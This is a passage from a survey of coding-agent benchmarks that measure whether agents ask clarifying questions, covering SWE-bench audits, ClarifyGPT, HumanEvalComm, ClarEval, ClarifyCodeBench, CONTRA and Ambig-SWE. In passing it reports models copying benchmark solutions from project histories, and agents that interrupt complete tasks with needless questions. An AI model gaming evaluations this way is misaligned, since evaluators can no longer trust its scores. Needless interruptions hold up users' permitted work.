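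| OpenAI, July: engineers | Pro | Any of the four defects | 249 of 731 (34.1%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | Tests that reject some reasonable fix | 258 of 731 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | Unstated test requirement as the main defect | 141 of 731 (19%) |

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks. In 247 of them, the main problem was the grading software or environment, which is unrelated to the statement. They assign each task to a single category, so some of the 339 tasks in other categories may also have unstated requirements. Judging by the table, hidden tests go beyond the statement in roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks in both benchmarks.

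A user could fill only some of these gaps by answering a question. Users may well have a view on the details behind a score of 3, because those details are visible in the program's behavior, but few users could say in advance what a private function should be called. On SWE-bench Verified, 78 of the 117 flagged tasks scored 3, as did 143 of the 258 on SWE-bench Pro.

### Loosening the tests or completing the statement

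A flag is only a judgement that some correct fix would fail the test, so Aggarwal and Hu looked for such fixes among the patches from the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They took 2,186 patches that broke no existing behaviour and failed only the tests of the new behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the flagged tests to remove requirements that the issue had left unspecified. The rewritten tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the gold patch and the submissions that had passed before.

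Of the failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests. Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% passed the loosened versions, most of them from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each of the five, and in four of the tasks these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In a further run, the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged, and it changed none of the unflagged ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model had been one of the two judges.

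So at most 61% of those patches were actually correct. It still seems likely that many were, because 61% is further above the forced comparison than the choice of tasks alone would easily explain.

Dan and colleagues instead kept the tests and completed the statements. They required each statement to mention any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. For each repair, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the revised text, and the repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. This is a better check than asking a reader whether the text seems clear, because it shows that someone can write a passing solution from it.

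One repaired task comes from vuls, a security scanner. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac and use the folder name when an application's own name is unreadable. Agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample` because the gold patch strips the ending. No system had ever passed. After the engineers added to the task that the `.app` ending should be removed, all five systems they tried passed.

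An agent could have asked about this requirement, and a short answer would have been enough. Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements were similarly brief additions giving an exact value, string, order or function signature. Dan and colleagues look at 27 repaired statements in more detail. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. No agent asked a question in these runs, and the team had also fixed faults in the grading software, but the results suggest that adding one sentence of missing information can determine whether an agent solves a task.

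The other 22 tasks with unstated requirements had to be removed. Some of their tests check implementation details of the gold patch, so a complete task statement would have revealed the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* studies this trade-off by adding hints that reveal only the names of functions and other program elements. Revealing more names did not consistently help. On 40 Java tasks, agents solved 9 with each of two ways of choosing the names and 6 with each of two others. A name may help an agent avoid an import error, but the agent still has to work out what the function should do.

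### Scores and rankings

Unstated requirements lower scores. On average, the 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied resolve 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the rest, or about 75% overall. Dropping the flagged tasks would raise the average by 13 percentage points, but some of that increase would come from removing harder tasks, which are flagged more often. Regrading the existing patches with the loosened tests adds 33 to 60 resolved tasks per submission, with a median of 45, or 9 points.

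It is less clear whether the order of the models changes. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, some by as many as ten places. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites another automated audit in which leaving out faulty tasks also shifted the rankings. In Ding's study, by contrast, the ranking barely moved. That study checked statements and tests without running code and found gaps in 25 of 98 milestones. Agents failed 80.6% of the affected milestones and 48.4% of the others.

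These results need not conflict. If a gap lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking changes easily when scores are very close, as they are among the leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A submission that resolves 75% of 500 tasks has a margin of sampling error of nearly four points either way. Comparing two submissions on the same tasks narrows this, but *Coding Agents Have Converged* still finds too little evidence to separate neighbours in the ranking, so almost any regrading would reshuffle them. Aggarwal and Hu mention an earlier project that made the tests stricter, and all 30 leading submissions changed rank there too. When entries can't be reliably told apart, a move from fourth place to ninth is poor evidence that ambiguity had hidden which agent was better.

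Repairing the tasks didn't clearly rank the top models either. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Weaker systems are still distinguishable, with scores down to 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorization may have raised some of these scores, because the fixes predate the models.

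Ambiguity would distort a ranking more seriously if it systematically favoured some models. The most plausible cause is memory, because a model that has seen a project's later versions can supply a name that a more careful model without that knowledge could not work out. GPT-5.2's recollection of `edit_only` shows that this happens, but not how far it moves a model up the ranking. Looking up the fix has the same effect. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. However, the new benchmark has entirely different tasks, so the change can't be attributed to unstated requirements.

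There is therefore good evidence that ambiguity distorts the level of leaderboard scores, but only weak evidence that it changes the order of the models. For research on asking, the more practical problem is that the original tasks already contain gaps that researchers didn't plant. LHAW and HiL-Bench both draw on SWE-bench Pro, so an agent can get the answer to every planted gap and still fail because of one in the original task.

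## HumanEvalComm and later tests of questions about single functions

Short programming exercises largely avoid the problem of unintended gaps. Each involves writing one function or small program, and the instructions are usually complete, so a researcher can remove a detail and be fairly sure that nothing else is missing. The exercises also come without a repository, so a model can't look up the detail in existing code and has to ask or guess.

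The first studies of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, tested models such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, so their scores are out of date. Later researchers still use their methods.

### ClarifyGPT: comparing several attempts

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed detecting ambiguity by comparing how several programs written for the same request behave, rather than by asking a model whether the request is clear. The researchers reasoned that programs written for a clear request should behave alike, so differences in behavior probably mean that the request allows more than one reading.

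One of their examples is a request to sort a list of elements, which doesn't give the direction. Here is a slightly longer version:

> Sort a list of players by score.
> Return their names.

ClarifyGPT would handle it in four steps:

1. The model writes some inputs for the function, including awkward ones. A simple program then produces many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item. Suppose that one input is Cem 7, Ben 9, Ada 7.
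2. The model writes several programs, say five, with enough randomness for them to vary. ClarifyGPT runs all five on the same inputs. Three return Ben, Cem, Ada (highest score first) and two return Cem, Ada, Ben (lowest first).
3. Because the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT groups the programs by output and gives the model one program from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes a question: should the highest or the lowest score come first?
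4. ClarifyGPT adds the question and the user's answer to the request, and the model writes the final program.

If all five programs had agreed, ClarifyGPT would have treated the request as clear and returned one of them.

The method can fail when all the programs make the same wrong choice. Suppose the scores come from golf, so the user wants the lowest first, but the model sorts highest first nine times in ten. All five programs will then sort highest first with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and ClarifyGPT will return one of them without asking a question. With twenty programs, the probability would fall to 12%. If the model always sorts highest first, generating more programs will not help.

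All five programs are more likely to share an assumption about how to order ties. Python's built-in sort leaves tied players in their original order, so every program that uses it puts Cem before Ada. If all five use it and the user wants ties in alphabetical order, they are all wrong in the same way, and comparing them does not reveal the error. Shared assumptions like this may be common, given the evidence that models tend to repeat one interpretation of an underspecified requirement.

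The method can also raise false alarms, because programs differ when one of them has a bug. If each of five programs has a 10% chance of an error that shows up on the test inputs, at least one will have such an error 41% of the time, even if the request is clear.

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. It flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With answers from ten human participants, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. An existing tool that asked questions about every problem reached only 73.77%. But the participants could see the unit tests and their expected outputs while answering, so they could pass on details that few users would think to mention. The gain also depended on the worked examples in the prompts. With a simulated user, GPT-4's average over four problem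 sets rose from 68.02% to 75.75% when the prompts included three examples, but only to 68.59% when they included none.

### HumanEvalComm: counting who asks

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) tests whether models ask questions when they have the choice, whereas ClarifyGPT determines when they ask. An experienced engineer rewrote each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, to be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and a second engineer reviewed the changes. The work took about 130 hours and produced 762 variants, 270 of which combine two kinds of fault.

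One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list:

| Version | Description | First example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Elements incremented by 1 | [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4] |
| Ambiguous | Elements incremented by a number | [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4] |
| Incomplete | Elements incremented | None |
| Inconsistent | Elements incremented by 1 | [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 4, 5] |

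The "ambiguous" version is hardly ambiguous, since the example shows that the number is 1. A model can write correct code from it without asking, but the benchmark counts this as a failure to communicate. Wu and Fard acknowledge that the examples and function signatures repeatedly revealed the answer. To prevent this, they often put a wrong alternative next to the right one, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

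The model is prompted to write code or ask clarifying questions. The *communication rate* is the share of first replies that contain no code. The *good-question rate* is the share of first replies that ask questions that would recover the missing information, as judged by GPT-3.5.

The five models wrote code in 62% to 95% of their replies. DeepSeek Chat had the highest communication rate, 37.9%, and CodeQwen1.5 Chat the lowest, 4.8%. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reached 14.2%. It asked about 31.7% of the incomplete problems, but only 5.8% of the ambiguous ones and the same share of the inconsistent ones. Although it usually guessed on the inconsistent problems, it solved 53% of them, a relatively small drop from 66% of the originals, probably because the description was usually still correct and only the examples were wrong.

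The good-question rate is much less reliable. CodeQwen1.5 Chat scored 41.7% on it, although 95% of its replies contained code. Wu and Fard found that the judge sometimes counted explanations alongside code as good questions. The judge also supplied the answers, and it sometimes revealed missing information that the model had not asked for. Graduate students checked a sample and found that this happened in 33% to 41% of the four open models' replies that contained no questions, and in about 1% of ChatGPT's. The open models may therefore have written some of their correct programs without asking for the missing information.

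Nor does the communication rate give a model any credit for writing code and stating what it assumed.

Wu and Fard also built an agent called Okanagan that drafts code, looks for questions to ask about the problem, and rewrites the code using the answers. With ChatGPT as its model, Okanagan had a communication rate of 72.7% and solved 39.6% of the altered problems, compared with 31.3% for ChatGPT alone. On the original, complete problems, it solved only 27.5%, compared with 65.6% for ChatGPT alone. The experiment graded only the first reply to each complete problem, and Okanagan's was often a needless question. If it asked equally often on easy and hard problems, it must have asked about more than half of the complete ones.

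*ClarifyCoder* (2025), a follow-up led by Wu, fine-tunes models to ask questions before writing code when requirements are incomplete or ambiguous. The researchers made the training data by supplementing existing programming datasets with synthetic problems that need clarification. They report that fine-tuning significantly improved the models' communication and preserved their ability to write code.

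### Two benchmarks from 2026

By 2026, models had become much better at asking, at least when the gap was obvious and the instructions were firm. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove a problem's goal, remove a constraint, or replace a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". Three senior engineers reviewed the results and discarded or rewrote about 12%. The paper counts 750 source problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, but elsewhere says they all come from HumanEval.

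The simulated user in ClarEval is a lookup table. If an agent's question contains a keyword such as "sort order", the table returns the matching answer. Otherwise, it returns an instruction to follow standard best practices. A language model judged 200 of these exchanges and agreed with the table on 96.5% of them.

Li and colleagues tested eleven agents, counting bare models such as CodeLlama as agents. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing details over the whole conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%, and CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%. GPT-5-Coder needed an average of 1.49 turns to recover a detail because it tended to put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder needed the most turns, an average of 2.40. It might ask about the data type, wait for an answer, and only then ask about the sort order.

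The average counts only the details that an agent recovers, so it can make agents that give up early look better than they are. The coding tool Aider with GPT-5 averaged 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6% of the details, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.90 and recovered nearly all of them. Li and colleagues therefore also report a combined score that gives less credit for details recovered later. On this score, Claude Opus 4.1 came second at 0.605, behind GPT-5-Coder at 0.722, and Aider came tenth at 0.290.

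Many of the gaps in ClarEval are obvious. In one request, the user says only that they have a list of integers and want a function "to process them". GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the altered problems without clarification and 89.02% with it. Nobody could reliably guess what such a request means, so the difference mainly reflects how much information the rewriting removed.

The gaps in ClarifyCodeBench, which appeared in July 2026, are less obvious. Fang and colleagues made 419 LiveCodeBench problems ambiguous by deleting information. Of these, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three, an average of 1.65 per problem. The model must either ask exactly one question or submit its code. If GPT-4o judges that a question matches one of the gaps, the model gets the deleted information. Otherwise, it is told that the point is not ambiguous.

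The main score, the *turn-discounted key question rate* (TKQR), gives more credit for useful questions that come early. Let K be the number of planted gaps and n the number of questions the model asks. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i matches a gap that no earlier question has covered, and 0 otherwise. Then:

gain = h₁/log₂(2) + h₂/log₂(3) + … + hₙ/log₂(n + 1)

TKQR = gain ÷ the gain if the first min(n, K) questions had all matched new gaps

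A match on the first question is worth 1, on the second 0.63 and on the third 0.5. Suppose the sorting request has two planted gaps, the direction and the order of ties. A model that first asks about something irrelevant and then about the direction scores 0.63 ÷ 1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks the same two questions in the opposite order scores 1 ÷ 1.63, or 0.61.

If the model asks only about the direction and then writes its code, it scores a perfect 1 despite having no information about ties, because n is 1 and the comparison stops after the first question. TKQR therefore measures whether a model asks its useful questions first, but not whether it asks enough of them. Fang and colleagues add a second score that penalizes asking too few or too many questions.

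No model did well on either measure:

| Model | TKQR | Questions per task | Solved after any questions | Solved with full statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

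GPT-5 asked fewer than half as many questions as DeepSeek-V3.2 but solved more tasks, so the success rate largely reflects programming skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5's TKQR stayed at 0.12 when it was allowed to reason at length before answering.

How often the models asked depended heavily on what was missing. Three of the models asked about two-thirds of the missing units, such as seconds or minutes, but none asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, which include how to break ties. ClarifyGPT's check can also easily overlook missing comparison rules.

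Fang and colleagues describe a sharp decline when a problem has several gaps, but the decline is about what one would expect if a model found each gap independently. The best model covered the gap in 30% of tasks with one gap. The best result for covering both gaps in tasks with two was 8%, and hardly any model covered all three in tasks with three. A model that finds each gap independently 30% of the time would find both of two gaps 9% of the time and all three 2.7% of the time. The decline therefore isn't evidence that several gaps together confuse a model.

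Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 82.3% of the missing details in ClarEval but can't have covered more than 18% of the gaps in ClarifyCodeBench, where it asked 0.29 questions per task and tasks had 1.65 gaps on average. One likely reason for the difference is that ClarEval's gaps are obvious. ClarEval also has firmer instructions, which tell agents not to guess what an unclear request means, and it lets them ask several things at once.

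### CONTRA: testing the question before asking it

ClarifyGPT looks for programs that behave differently and then writes a question to explain the difference. CONTRA, which the ClarifyCodeBench team released in October 2026, writes the questions first and then checks whether different answers would lead to different programs.

CONTRA begins by repeatedly asking the model for possible questions, until two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a limit. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers. CONTRA drops questions that don't concern the required behaviour and questions that the statement already answers. To drop a question as already answered, the model must cite the text that answers it.

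CONTRA then tests the question by running code. The model writes three programs for each of the two answers, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

In the sorting task, a question about ties would pass. With the input Cem 7, Ben 9, Ada 7, programs that keep the original order put Cem before Ada, and those that sort ties alphabetically put Ada before Cem. The question would pass even though the model would have kept the original order every time by default. A question about whether to use merge sort or insertion sort would fail, because both normally produce the same list. The vote also prevents a bug in a single program from making a question look important. But CONTRA can only test questions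 that the model generates, so it will still miss any assumption that those questions don't cover.

Finally, CONTRA chooses and asks the user up to five questions, one at a time. After each answer, it reconsiders which remaining questions are still necessary.

Fang and colleagues compared this with three other methods on ClarifyCodeBench, including 80 problems with nothing missing. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

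| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| A second model reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 38.3% |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions were not about the gaps planted in the tasks. Fang and colleagues point out that the programs it generates can disagree because of coding errors. Even with newer models, disagreement is not a reliable sign of ambiguity.

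When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, 59% of its questions addressed a gap (precision), but they covered only 15% of the gaps (recall), so its main fault was asking too little. CONTRA raised recall to 37%, but precision fell to 50%.

The execution test accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. Without it, CONTRA's F1 with GPT-5-mini falls from 35.4% to 32.6%. Precision drops by eight points but recall rises by four, so the test also removes some good questions. Reconsidering the questions after each answer matters more, since F1 falls to 26.7% without that step.

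Better questions led to only slightly more correct programs. GPT-5.5 solved 62.5% of the altered problems when it decided for itself, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 64.6% with CONTRA. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA raised the share from 56.1% to 57.3%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The models may already guess many of the missing details correctly, or may make errors that no answer would prevent. CONTRA also leaves most of the missing details unresolved, and one wrong guess is enough to fail a task.

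Another comparison ran the small model Qwen3.8-27B in two coding scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenHands. Claude Code covered 6.3% of the gaps and asked needless questions on 4 of the 80 complete problems. OpenHands covered 8.4% but asked needlessly on 26. The scaffold can therefore greatly change how often a model asks needless questions without making it much better at finding gaps. CONTRA, with the same model, covered 20.7% of the gaps and asked needlessly on 4 problems.

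### Gaps that may not be gaps

All these recall figures assume that the planted gaps are real. Two of the examples in the ClarifyCodeBench paper suggest that some are not.

One problem describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, followed by up to 100 instructions to add or remove a card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The model didn't ask about this, and its code started with an empty stack and crashed. But the remaining text still says that the stack starts with 100 cards, so it can't run out before the last instruction. The deleted sentence was therefore redundant, and the model misread a complete problem.

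The other problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted an example showing that ABC becomes ABCBA. The model returned the string followed by its reverse, which gives ABCCBA. This is not the shortest palindrome, which the statement still asks for. In both cases, a careful programmer would have had no reason to ask.

Two examples don't show how common false gaps are, and two doctoral students had checked that each gap was genuine. Still, every false gap lowers the recall of models that rightly don't ask about it. Models also lose precision when they ask sensible questions about details the annotators overlooked. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that memorization may also raise some scores, because the original problems are public.

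Li and colleagues nevertheless compare their benchmark to a unit test, which checks one small part of a program in isolation. They argue that an agent that can't clarify the sort order of a list can't be trusted to clarify the architecture of a project. A poor result on a short problem is a useful warning, because the agent has so little text in which to overlook something. But it doesn't show how the agent would behave in a repository, where it might find the right sort order in a neighbouring function and not need to ask. A good result is even harder to extend to larger projects, because in a short exercise the whole gap is visible before the agent writes any code, whereas in a larger task it may appear only midway, as in HiL-Bench.

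Fang and colleagues made a first attempt to apply their method to existing projects with a CONTRA plugin for Claude Code. Instead of asking questions in advance, the plugin reviews the changes after Claude Code has finished and lists decisions the user may want to confirm. On 40 single-function tasks from six Python projects, it listed 262 decisions, of which 116 were missing from the list drawn from Claude Code's own report.

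Without the plugin, Claude Code's final messages mentioned 70 decisions, but only 2.9% of these entries explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what the alternative was. With the plugin, 46.3% of entries did. In a demonstration with one small request, Claude Code took 40 seconds to write the code, and the plugin took another 90 seconds to produce its report.

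## Ambig-SWE: GitHub issues with the details removed

Ambig-SWE tests agents that can search a repository for missing details before asking the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, whose issues had each passed a clarity check by three developers, and shortened every issue to remove most of its details. They studied how much an agent gains from a user's answers, whether it notices that it needs them, and what it asks. The first version of the study tested four models from 2024, and a later version added Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, both from 2025.

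### Shortening the issues

GPT-4o wrote the short versions, following a prompt to make each summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from it but clear enough to convey the general problem. On average, 18% of the words in an original issue reappear in its summary. Half of the summaries keep at most 3% of the issue's specific names.

Some summaries still contain a lot of detail. One concerns `InheritDocstrings`, which copies documentation from a parent class to its subclasses in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. According to the summary, it fails on properties because it relies on a check that recognises only functions. An agent can search for that name, read the check and probably fix it without asking. Another summary omits the name of the faulty method, `Header.fromstring`, and describes only a method that fails on byte input in Python 3, while its counterpart accepts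 both text and binary data. The agent could search for such a pair of methods, but asking the user which one they mean would be quicker.

In the main experiment, each agent attempted the tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Can it ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue and the developers' discussion of it | No |
| Hidden | The summary | No |
| Interaction | The summary | Yes, in up to three exchanges |

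GPT-4o also simulates the user, who has the original issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that need changing. An agent in the full condition doesn't get that list, so an agent that asks good questions could in principle do better than one that starts with the complete issue.

The prompt for the interaction condition tells the agent that the user has hidden some details and that it should ask for them. This condition therefore measures how well agents use the answers. A separate experiment tests whether they notice that details are missing.

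### What the answers were worth

All six models resolved significantly more tasks with interaction than without it, and significantly fewer than with the full issue. The figures for the four older models are as follows:

| Model | Resolved after asking | Share of its full-condition rate | Implied full-condition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | about 80% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | about 80% | about 34% |
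| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | about 9% |

The paper states the first two resolve rates. The other two follow from a breakdown of the results by whether the agent learned which files to change. For the Claude models, the same breakdown gives 39.9% and 27.8%, close to the stated figures.

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the largest relative gain from interaction, 74%, but that was a rise from only about 15% of tasks solved to about 27%. Saying that it reached 80% of its full-condition rate also overstates the benefit of interaction, because it reached nearly half of that rate without asking anything. Removing the details lowered its rate by about 18 percentage points, and the answers restored about 11 of them. DeepSeek-V2 gained less than three points from interaction.

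The paper is inconsistent about how often the two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, resolve issues after asking questions. One passage gives 46% and 41.8%, but the breakdown by file locations implies about 62% and 55%. The lower figures may come from earlier runs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave these two models a newer scaffold, revised prompts and up to 100 steps, whereas the older models had 30. Comparisons between the two generations therefore also reflect these differences in setup.

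The weaker models did much better when they learned the file locations. DeepSeek-V2 obtained them in 31% of tasks and resolved 13.2% of those, but only 4.6% of the rest, which is below its rate in the hidden condition. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that it relied on being told where to look and wasted turns searching when it wasn't. Since DeepSeek-V2 chose when to ask for locations, the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained locations in only 9% of tasks and still resolved 37.9% of the others. Reliance on file locations matters outside the benchmark because someone like the owner of the billing application would not know which file to name.

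### Whether agents notice that something is missing

For the second experiment, the researchers randomly gave each agent either the original issue or the summary and allowed it to ask questions. They tried three prompts:

- The *neutral* prompt tells the agent to ask if anything important is unclear and otherwise to go ahead without unnecessary questions.
- *Moderate encouragement* tells it to check carefully for missing details first, and to skip questions only when it is absolutely sure that it has everything.
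- *Strong encouragement* adds that its success depends on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome.

When the prompt contained nothing about asking questions, the models almost never asked any, even about severely shortened issues. The table compares the three prompts. Each cell gives the false-positive rate (how often the model asked about an original issue), followed by the false-negative rate (how often it didn't ask about a summary).

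| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with the strongest prompt had the best accuracy, 89%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% with moderate encouragement. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as random guessing.

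Llama asked about originals and summaries at nearly the same rate, so encouraging it only changed how often it asked. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often the more the prompt encouraged it, and the researchers have no explanation for this. A stronger prompt normally reduces missed questions but adds needless ones, as it did between the first two prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, the strongest prompt reduced both. If about half of the 500 tasks appeared with the original issue, the drop in false positives from 8% to 3% amounts to roughly a dozen tasks, so it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on this result.

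A model that rarely chooses to ask questions may still ask useful ones when required to, and make good use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder kept skipping the chance to interact in the main experiment, so the researchers added a compulsory step in which it could output only questions. It then asked about six per task, and its resolve rate rose significantly. Claude Haiku 3.5, a milder case, missed at least two-thirds of the summaries in the detection test, yet gained more than any other model when it had to ask.

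The detection figures count only questions asked in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this limit because models that don't ask early rarely ask later. But an agent that reads the code for ten turns, finds two conflicting definitions and then asks about them is counted as missing the gap in the issue.

### When most requests are complete

Half of the issues in the detection test were incomplete. If incomplete requests are much rarer in practice, even a low false-positive rate produces many needless interruptions.

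Suppose that a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks and 10% of them are underspecified, so 100 need a question and 900 don't. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 misses 44% of the 100 and asks about the other 56. It also asks about 8% of the 900, which makes 72 needless interactions. The same calculation for other models and prompts gives these results:

| Model and prompt | Needed interactions | Needless interactions | Missed gaps | Share of interactions that were needed |
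|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56 | 72 | 44 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82 | 27 | 18 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91 | 216 | 9 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V2, neutral | 69 | 270 | 31 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 91 | 855 | 9 | 10% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 84% accurate in the experiment, but here seven in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Llama does no better than an agent that chooses at random which tasks to ask about. Accuracy also becomes misleading, because Qwen 3 Coder now makes the right decision 90% of the time by never asking, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the neutral prompt does so 88% of the time.

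How annoying an agent is therefore depends heavily on what share of requests are incomplete. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 has as many needed interactions as needless ones when 12.5% of tasks are underspecified, close to the 2024 raters' majority-vote estimate. If the true share were 38.3%, as under OpenAI's one-objection rule, about four in five of its interactions would be needed. With the strongest prompt, needed and needless interactions are equal when only 3.5% of tasks are underspecified.

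The example assumes that the agent would make errors at the same rates on ordinary requests. It would probably miss more real gaps, because few users leave out as much as GPT-4o's summaries do. Some of the questions counted as needless might also be useful, since issues in SWE-bench Verified can still leave out small details, and the 2026 audits found hidden tests that depend on details missing from the issues.

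### Reading the code before asking

The models' questions differed in number and kind:

| Model | Questions per task |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 |

To estimate how much the agents learned, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a model that converts a text into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They converted what the agent knew before the conversation (Q) and what it knew afterwards (P), then calculated:

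information gain = 1 − (P · Q) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Llama scored 0.101. Qwen 3 Coder asked about 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but scored almost the same.

This measure shows how much the text changed, not how useful the answers were, so a long, irrelevant answer also moves the vector. The researchers acknowledge that it gives all information equal weight. They also measured how close the agent's knowledge came to the original issue, but the models scored almost the same, partly because the original issues contain links and bits of conversation that aren't needed for the fix. When GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were, Llama averaged 3.58 and the other models about 4.

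Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 had nearly identical information gains (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku resolved 26.8%. As in the tests with single functions, programming skill limits how much a good question can help.

The examples show more clearly which questions are worth asking. On the `InheritDocstrings` issue, Llama asked about known workarounds, and the simulated user said it didn't have that information. DeepSeek asked what the class was for and how it currently worked, which it could have read in the code. Haiku asked where the class was, which a search would have found. Qwen asked whether "properties" meant Python's `@property`, which it did. On the issue about byte input, both Sonnet models asked which method was failing and requested an example input.

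According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Sonnet models usually explored the repository first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They tended to ask how the program should behave or exactly how it failed, which the person reporting a bug can often answer. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that a user often wouldn't know, and each question used up part of a limited conversation. Haiku followed the same three-question template for every issue.

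The comparison with Qwen 3 Coder is a little unfair on this point, because it had to ask questions before it could explore anything. The standard prompt also suggests asking before exploring, but the Sonnet models explored first anyway. For the invoice request, an agent that explored first would replace "What does overdue mean?" with "The dashboard uses one day and the mailer uses 14. Which should the export use?", which the owner can answer in a word.

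### How realistic the summaries are

Real issues can be just as vague as GPT-4o's summaries. The paper cites one from sympy stating only that the library needs ASCII printing for singularity functions, with no code or example. But it also cites a Django issue about a command whose messages go to the wrong output. That issue names the functions and the flag involved and describes how to see the problem. If one essential fact were missing from it, an agent would have to notice the omission among many correct details. The summaries strip out nearly everything at once, which should make the gap easier to notice, but Claude Sonnet 4 still missed 44% of them with the neutral prompt.

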